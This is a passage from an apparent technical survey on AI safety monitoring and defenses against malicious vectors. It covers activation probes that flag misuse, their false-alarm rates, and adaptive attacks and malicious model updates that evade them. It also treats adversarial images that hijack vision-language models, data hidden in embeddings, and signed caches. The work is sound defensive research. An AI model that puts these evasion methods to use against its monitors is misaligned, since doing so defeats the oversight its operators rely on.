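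Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target without new labels. But an attacker may try to tamper with the stored prompts. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of them with harmful prompts that scored highly, the reset probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The planted prompts used up the whole 1% false-alarm allowance, which pushed the threshold above the scores of nearly all attacks.

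### When attacks are rare

Attacks made up more than half of SALLIE's test set, but they are usually rare in ordinary traffic. If 10 of 100,000 inputs are attacks, a detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs would catch 9 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than one in 100 of its alarms would be correct. Catching every attack would add only one more correct alarm, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would remove about 900 false alarms.

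This problem doesn't show up in F1 when the test set is balanced. At the rates SALLIE achieved on Gemma 4 images, the same 100,000 inputs would produce about 650 false alarms, and F1 would fall from 0.98 to about 0.03. A few hundred harmless images are also too few to show that the false alarm rate is low enough. With the recalibrated threshold, SALLIE raised no false alarms on 460 images on Phi-3.5, but Azov and colleagues calculate that a true rate of up to 0.8% would be consistent with this result. At 0.8%, the 100,000 inputs would produce about 800 false alarms.

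AUC does not account for the alarm threshold or how common attacks are. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) adds that a monitor with an AUC of 0.998 may have learned some difference between the malicious and benign examples other than the malicious content itself.

The harm from 1,000 false alarms depends on how the system responds to an alarm. Refusing 1,000 legitimate requests to stop 9 attacks would annoy many users, but running a slower, more accurate check on the 1,009 flagged inputs out of 100,000 adds little computation.

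### Probes in laboratories' models

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a linear probe uses the internal vectors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score every exchange for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Only if the score passes a threshold does a separate language model, which uses more compute, classify the exchange. The system then combines the two scores.

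Anthropic ran the system on real traffic for a month in shadow mode, so its decisions didn't affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges for an extra check, and the full system would have refused 0.05%.

In the earlier example, a second check of the 1,009 flagged inputs would leave about 8 attacks and 10 false alarms if it also caught 90% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs, and if its errors were unrelated to the probe's. In practice, some inputs will mislead both. But Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, so the probe adds some independent evidence.

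In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes Google deployed in Gemini. When choosing thresholds, they weighted false alarms on unrelated traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The probe they selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of short, unrelated prompts. It missed about 9% of short attacks, 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story.

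A linear probe that averaged its scores over every token missed 99.1% of attacks in very long prompts, probably because the harmless tokens diluted the signal. The selected probe, which uses the highest score from any run of ten tokens, missed 3.0%.

In November 2026, Reflection AI reported results for a probe on its Beam model (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*). With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of difficult harmless sessions in validation, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages. Kimi K3, a language model that read the text instead, caught 72.7%. Running the probe on an additional graphics processor reduced Beam's output speed by 0.6%.

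These tests show that probes can be accurate and use little enough compute for large services. However, all the tests used text requests, so they don't show how well probes detect altered images or vectors that a client submits directly.

### New attacks and attackers who know the detector

A detector trained on harmless data should handle new attacks better than one trained on examples of particular attacks, and SelfGuard's results partly support this. Its AUC was between 0.963 and 0.986 on newer jailbreak collections. It fell to 0.854 on SIUO, a collection in which the picture and question are each harmless alone but unsafe together.

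Defenders can retrain a detector when a new attack appears, but this may cause more false alarms. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) retrained a detector on malicious pop-ups that had compromised two web agents about 90% of the time. The compromise rate fell to zero on both agents, but the false-alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 38.9% on one and 76.7% on the other. The detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general.

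An attacker who knows the detector can search for inputs that achieve the attacker's goal and still get a low score. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), a probe on a Llama model caught every attack of two simpler kinds but only 65% of attacks chosen to minimise the probe's score. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Jing and colleagues tested their detectors against such an attacker. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

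Reflection AI's probe cut the estimated success rate of adaptive attacks on Beam from 8.27% to 0.56%. But Alfano and colleagues tested it by replaying recorded attacks adapted to Beam, so the estimate doesn't show how well the probe would stop attackers who adapt to the probe itself.

A supplier can also change the model instead of the input. Shire and Kim trained malicious model updates meant to hide one category of harmful request from an existing probe. The updates succeeded for one of the three categories they targeted, in three of five training runs, and two checks that need no new labels did not detect the change. Testing the updated model on labelled harmful prompts from every category did detect it.

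Defenders can reply that a detector can be useful without stopping every attacker. Someone without the model's weights has to find a way past it by trial and error, and each failed attempt may raise an alarm. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts trying to break Anthropic's combined system. They found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

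Linear probes also need little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. An operator can therefore run a probe on everything, even if it only catches careless attackers and helps the operator decide where to use more computation.

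As with HandoffGuard, though, the operator has to keep the detector's weights secret, because an attacker who can run copies of both the model and the detector can practise attacks without alerting the operator.

A detector used as a first filter also needs a second check for the inputs it flags. A language model can reread a suspicious conversation, and an image classifier can examine the original photograph. But a soft prompt may have no equivalent text, and a cache may arrive without its source document. The operator would then have to either reject the vectors or ask the sender for the original text and have the receiving model process it again.

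## Robust encoders, narrower channels and signed vectors

Developers can change the interface itself instead of adding a detector to look for bad vectors. They can train the encoder so that small changes to a picture barely move its embedding, limit what a vector can carry, or attach a tag to each vector showing who produced it.

### Training an encoder to ignore small changes

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, retrained CLIP's vision encoder to make it less sensitive to altered photographs. For each training image x, their method, FARE, tries to reduce

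max ‖E′(x + δ) − E(x)‖² over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where E is the original encoder and E′ the new one. The training software first runs ten steps of an attack to find a change δ that moves the new encoder's output far from E(x). It then adjusts E′ so that the altered picture gets the embedding that the original encoder gave the clean picture. Clean pictures also keep roughly their old embeddings, so a developer can put E′ into an existing vision-language model without retraining the connector or the language model. Training used the ImageNet photographs without their labels and took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training.

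An earlier method, TeCoA, trained the encoder to keep assigning the correct ImageNet label. Its loss used cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length, but LLaVA's connector receives unnormalized vectors. LLaVA's caption score on clean COCO photographs fell from 115.5 to 88.3 with TeCoA's encoder and to 102.4 with FARE's, both trained at 4/255.

The table shows LLaVA-1.5 7B with FARE encoders trained at two budgets. The attacker knew all the weights and optimised through the whole model to make its answers wrong.

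| Encoder | COCO captions, clean | COCO captions, attacked at 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

Even the more robust encoder loses more than half of its performance under attack. It is much better at preventing the attacker from controlling the answer. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output one of six exact sentences, including a link to a website and advice to sell stocks, on 25 images each. With the original encoder, the attack succeeded every time. With the encoder trained at 4/255, the attack never succeeded at budgets up to 4/255, even after 10,000 steps per image.

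The accuracy lost on clean images varies by subject. Across 13 classification datasets, average accuracy fell from 73.1% to 61.1% with the encoder trained at 4/255, but on satellite images it fell from 62.6% to 18.3%. LLaVA also made more mistakes about which objects were in a picture. A developer should therefore test a robust encoder on the images the product will receive.

The robust encoder gave some protection against jailbreak images, which usually have larger perturbation budgets. At a budget of 64/255, an altered image led LLaVA to answer 36 of 40 harmful prompts with the original encoder and 23 with the robust one. With an unaltered image, it answered 12 and 13, respectively. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

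### Limiting the loss of accuracy

Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, found that FARE loses much of its clean accuracy early in training, when the embeddings of clean images drift away from the originals. LORE keeps FARE's objective and adds a limit for nearly every image x:

‖E′(x) − E(x)‖² ≤ ρ‖E(x)‖²

A smaller ρ keeps the new encoder closer to the original but leaves less room to gain robustness. During training, a small second network sets a penalty for each image and raises it when the image exceeds the limit.

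LORE did better than FARE on clean and attacked images when both were trained at 4/255 on a smaller CLIP model than the one in *Robust CLIP*. Across 13 datasets, LORE averaged 50.2% accuracy on clean images, FARE 44.7% and the original encoder 64.0%. Under attack at 4/255, LORE scored 22.5%, FARE 18.2% and the original zero. On a small version of DINOv2, another vision encoder, FARE was slightly more robust, scoring 51.2% at 2/255 compared with 50.0% for LORE, although LORE's clean accuracy was eight points higher.

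The limit also guarantees that the cosine similarity between a clean image and any caption changes by at most 2√ρ, which is 0.63 when ρ = 0.1. In ImageBind, a photograph's similarity with its own caption averages only about 0.3, so a change that large could easily rank a wrong caption first. The measured accuracy is therefore better evidence that LORE preserves what the encoder learned.

Both methods protect mainly against changes about as large as those in training. A CLIP model that Khodabandeh and colleagues trained at 4/255 correctly classified 71.5% of clean ImageNet-100 images, 34.7% of images attacked at 4/255 and 9.1% of those attacked at 8/255. Recent attacks on commercial models used 16/255, and GapAttack used 32/255. Sawai and Zhou discuss both defences but tested GapAttack only on encoders without them, so its success rate against a robust encoder is unknown.

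More adversarial training may make encoders more robust. Malik and colleagues attribute the stronger robustness of some large encoders to adversarial training on image-text pairs from across the web, before any fine-tuning on ImageNet. But this training targets small perturbations, and an attacker can instead upload an entirely different picture, such as a photograph of written instructions. The encoder isn't trained to treat that picture as an attack.

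### What a certified guarantee covers

Tests against known attacks can't rule out a better attack. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that holds for every change up to a certain size, whatever attack produces it. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) apply it to embeddings in *Feature-Space Smoothing*. They add random noise to many copies of a picture, embed each copy and average the results. If an attacker alters the picture slightly, the noisy copies of the original and altered pictures cover nearly the same range of images, so the two averages can't differ much.

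The guarantee depends on how well the encoder copes with noise. Let S be ½(1 + c), where c is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the noisy copies and the clean embedding. If σ is the strength of the noise and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, the smoothed embedding of the altered picture keeps a similarity of at least 0.5 with the clean embedding for every change of length up to

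R = σ(Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹(0.75))

For example, if c = 0.9, then S = 0.95. With σ = 0.5, R is 0.5 × (1.645 − 0.674), or about 0.49.

Ordinary encoders perform poorly on noisy inputs. Xia and colleagues added a network that removes noise before the encoder and another that corrects the embedding afterwards. At σ = 0.5, these additions raised the average R from 0.101 to 0.455 for CLIP and from 0.134 to 0.514 for SigLIP 2.

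These radii measure the total length of a change, while budgets such as 4/255 limit each colour value separately. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing each value by 1/255 gives a change of length √150,528 / 255, or about 1.5. CLIP's average radius of 0.455 would therefore cover changing every value by only about 0.3/255, which is less than the 1/255 that Zhang, Jha and colleagues used to control a classifier.

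In practice, the smoothed encoder resisted larger changes than the guarantee covers. Against the stronger of two white-box attacks, 98% of CLIP embeddings kept a similarity of at least 0.5 when the change had length 2, 58.2% at length 4 and 5.4% at length 8. A length of 8 corresponds to changing every value by about 5/255.

A similarity of 0.5 also may not preserve the answer. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.30 with the right caption and 0.20 with a wrong one, and the captions have a similarity of 0.70 with each other. According to the formula that Xia and colleagues derive, the altered embedding must keep a similarity above

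√(1 − (0.30 − 0.20)² / (2(1 − 0.70))) ≈ 0.99

with the clean one to guarantee that the right caption stays first. The picture in the earlier example, with c = 0.9, would get no such guarantee at any size of change.

Certification is also slow. Xia and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per picture to estimate S. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples can suffice with little loss. It also extends certificates to generated text by having a classifier judge the outputs, which requires a limit on the classifier's error rate. Jain and colleagues consider certificates best suited to a single component such as an encoder, because certifying the whole process of combining inputs, following instructions and writing an answer remains difficult.

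### Reducing what the vectors can carry

If a picture enters a language model as 256 vectors of 4,096 numbers, with 16 bits per number, the vectors can hold

256 × 4,096 × 16 = 16,777,216 bits

Clipping sets any number outside a chosen range to the nearest limit. This would weaken attacks that need extreme values, such as multiplying cache entries by eight. But if a number's possible values are evenly spaced, halving the range removes only one of its 16 bits. Rounding each number to 4 bits removes 12, but still leaves 4.2 million bits in total.

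Rounding helps against hidden data only if the system discards the original vectors. *VectorSmuggle* found that Qdrant's 8-bit setting compressed the copy used for searching but kept the original, so someone reading the stored vectors could still recover the hidden message. Product quantisation, by contrast, replaces the stored vector.

A codebook is much more restrictive. An image tokenizer computes a vector for each slot and replaces it with the nearest entry in a fixed list. With 8,192 entries, each choice carries 13 bits, so 256 slots hold

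256 × 13 = 3,328 bits

This is about 5,000 times less than the unrestricted vectors can hold. A codebook also blocks soft prompts and other vectors that are not on the list, if the receiver accepts only entry numbers and looks up the vectors itself.

However, 3,328 bits can still specify about 196 tokens of arbitrary text at 17 bits each, which is longer than many malicious instructions. A harmful message may also be much shorter. For example, an attacker who wants the model to mistake cats for dogs needs only codes that mean "dogs", and any useful image interface must be able to carry those. Limiting the number of bits reduces how many messages are possible, but doesn't filter out the harmful ones.

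### Attacks on image codebooks

A codebook can protect an encoder by rounding away small changes, but it can also magnify them. Suppose a one-dimensional codebook has entries at 0 and 1. Moving a value from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the chosen entry from 0 to 1, so a shift of 0.02 becomes a shift of 1.

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) attacked the encoder's vectors before they are replaced with codebook entries, pushing them as far as possible from the clean picture's vectors. The attack needs access to the tokenizer's encoder, but not to the codebook or the language model. They then retrained the encoders with FARE's objective, leaving the codebooks and all other components unchanged.

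The table gives average accuracy for the UniTok and TiTok tokenizers under attacks on the whole system. In the last two columns, the tokenizer's encoder was trained at 8/255.

| Tokenizer and task | Original, clean | Original, attacked at 4/255 | Retrained, clean | Retrained, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniTok, image classification | 84.1% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 50.1% |
| TiTok, classification and retrieval | 77.3% | 0.6% | 72.2% | 38.3% |
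| UniTok with Llama 2 7B, questions about images | 66.9% | 6.4% | 59.1% | 39.4% |

Without retraining, the codebooks gave almost no protection. Retraining helped considerably but lowered clean accuracy by 5 to 8 points. Training at larger perturbation budgets eventually hurt performance. On questions about images, the encoder trained at 16/255 did worse than the one trained at 12/255 on both clean and attacked images.

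Attackers could also choose the output. Bhagwatkar and colleagues made the model describe a train at a station as a panda in a zoo by matching the image's vectors to those of another picture. An attack through the whole model made it ask the user to transfer money to a particular account. In these examples, the model described the original scenes when it used a retrained encoder.

*Q-MLLM* (2025) makes a stronger case for codebooks. It argues that choosing the nearest entry blocks the gradients an attacker needs, and reports that a gradient-based jailbreak made little progress against its model. But an attacker can get around the blocked step by optimising through a smooth approximation of it. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) did this in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* with Chameleon, which also converts images into tokens. Their images drew out harmful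 information for 72.5% of prompts. *Q-MLLM*'s result is therefore evidence that its model resists one attack, but doesn't establish that codebooks stop gradient-based attacks in general.

### Passing text instead

The strictest option is to stop passing vectors. A separate model can describe a photograph in words and send only the caption to the language model. A caption of 65 tokens carries at most about 1,100 bits, and an operator can read and filter it.

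The captioner still has a vision encoder, so an altered photograph of two cats can produce a caption about two dogs. A jailbreak image might also make the captioner write a malicious instruction. The operator gains a chance to notice that instruction, but the false caption about dogs looks normal.

A caption also leaves things out. If it mentions only two cats on a sofa, the language model can't answer a later question about the writing on one cat's collar. Giving the captioner the question first would help, but the system would have to process the picture again for each new question.

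The accuracy and speed lost by switching to text are easier to measure between language models. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, the Qwen3 8B system gave exact-match answers to 52.8% of 7,405 HotPotQA questions when agents exchanged caches and 37.8% when they exchanged short written statements. The estimated time per question, with specialists working in parallel, was 0.36 seconds with caches and 1.11 seconds with text. Sending the original documents instead of short statements would preserve more information and let a hardened model read untrusted text itself, but the receiving model would have to do the processing that a cache handoff is meant to avoid.

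### Authenticating a cache

None of these restrictions shows whether a vector came from the component that supposedly sent it. Brito and Baquero address this with a signed manifest for each cache, which lists the sender's identity, the session, the model, the data format and a hash of the sender's written statement. The manifest also includes a SHA-256 hash of the cache itself, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the cache changes.

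The sender computes a tag from the manifest and a secret key shared with the receiver, using a standard method called HMAC. When the cache arrives, the receiver recomputes the hash and tag and rejects the cache if either differs. An attacker who intercepts the cache can alter it and recompute its hash, but can't produce a matching tag without the key. Including the session in the manifest prevents the attacker from reusing an old cache in a new conversation, and including the statement's hash prevents them from pairing an honest cache with different text.

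In a replay of recorded experiments, the check accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. The recordings contained descriptions of the caches rather than all their numbers, so the replay didn't test the hashing of complete caches. In separate tests on actual numbers, the check rejected caches with a single changed value, reversed signs, the wrong session or the wrong key. The perfect score follows from the cryptography, so unlike a detector's accuracy, it should hold for any alteration made after the sender computes the tag, however normal the altered values look.

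A receiver also needs a fallback for when it rejects a cache. On HiddenBench, the strongest attack reduced the exact-match score to 0.077. Leaving out the affected specialist raised the score to 0.338, while using that specialist's written statement instead raised it only to 0.185. On 100 HotPotQA questions, the two options scored about the same, with 0.450 for leaving the specialist out and 0.460 for using its statement.

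Changing the cache invalidates its tag, so LCGuard has to hide private information before the sender computes the tag, and HandoffGuard has to correct the values after the receiver checks it. A mapper changes every value, so whoever runs it must check the original tag and create a new one for the translated cache.

### Signing stored embeddings

A shared key is awkward for a document database with many readers, because anyone who can check an HMAC tag can also forge one. Wanger's *VectorSmuggle* proposes VectorPin, a scheme that uses a private key for signing and a public key for checking. The embedding service signs a record containing the name of the embedding model, a hash of the source text, a hash of the vector and a timestamp. This record accompanies the vector.

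A reader who has the vector, the source text and the public key can tell apart a false signature, a changed vector, a text that differs from the one in the signed record, and a vector from the wrong model. Small rotations that no anomaly detector caught would fail the check because they change the vector's hash. Wanger presents this as a property of the design rather than an experimental result.

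Exact hashes also reject harmless changes. If a database returned vectors after lossy compression, such as product quantisation, legitimate signatures would fail verification. The operator would have to keep the original vectors or sign the compressed ones. A signature can also remain valid when someone copies the vector and its source text to another record or collection. To prevent this, the signed data has to include the record and collection identifiers, which are optional in the current version of VectorPin.

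Whether a signature stops Wanger's main attacker, an engineer who can add documents and alter their vectors, depends on when the vector is signed. If the embedding service signs each vector immediately, with a key the engineer can't use, any vector altered later will fail the check. If the engineer controls the signing service, they can use it to sign altered vectors. Corpus poisoning also passes the check, because the service correctly embeds and signs the attacker's text.

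The cache manifest has the same limitation. A compromised specialist can give a malicious cache a valid tag, so the receiver still has to decide whether to trust the sender.

Recomputing the vectors gives some protection against a dishonest signer. A receiver with the source text and the same model can embed the document again or rebuild the cache, then compare the results, allowing for small numerical differences. Recomputing every cache would remove the benefit of passing one, but random checks take less computation. If the receiver recomputes a random 5% of caches, it has about a 95% chance of catching a sender who corrupts 60 of them, but only a 5% chance of catching one who needs to corrupt a single cache.

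### Guidance for operators

Cisco's *Securing Vector Databases*, a white paper last revised in October 2024, mainly recommends conventional security measures. These include multi-factor authentication, giving each user only the permissions they need, audit logs, rate limits, and encryption of data in storage and in transit. The paper also advises operators to install security updates and keep an inventory of the software and AI components they use.

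Restricting who can write to the database is a sensible first defense against attackers who would alter its vectors. Cisco recommends validating inputs and looking for anomalies to guard against malicious vectors. Signatures would add protection against altered vectors that anomaly detectors miss. Input validation such as vLLM's format checks can also miss attacks, because a harmful soft prompt can be well formed.

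The table matches each safeguard to the four attacker positions. "No" means that the safeguard does not address that attacker directly.

| Safeguard | Attacker controls only the input | Attacker supplies a component | Attacker writes vectors | Attacker alters vectors in transit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust encoder | Partly, for small image changes | No | No | No |
| Certified smoothing | Yes, within the certified size | No | No | No |
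| Clipping or rounding | Little | Little | Partly, against extreme values and hidden data | Partly, for the same reasons |
| Fixed codebook | Little without robust training | Little | Blocks vectors outside the list | Blocks vectors outside the list |
| Text instead of vectors | Allows a filter to read the message | Allows a filter to read the message | Removes this route | Removes this route, but text needs authentication too |
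| Cache manifest | No | No | No, if the attacker can sign | Yes, while the key is secret |
| VectorPin | No | No | Yes, for changes after signing | Yes, for changes after signing |
| Database access control | No | No | Yes, if the attacker lacks permission | No |
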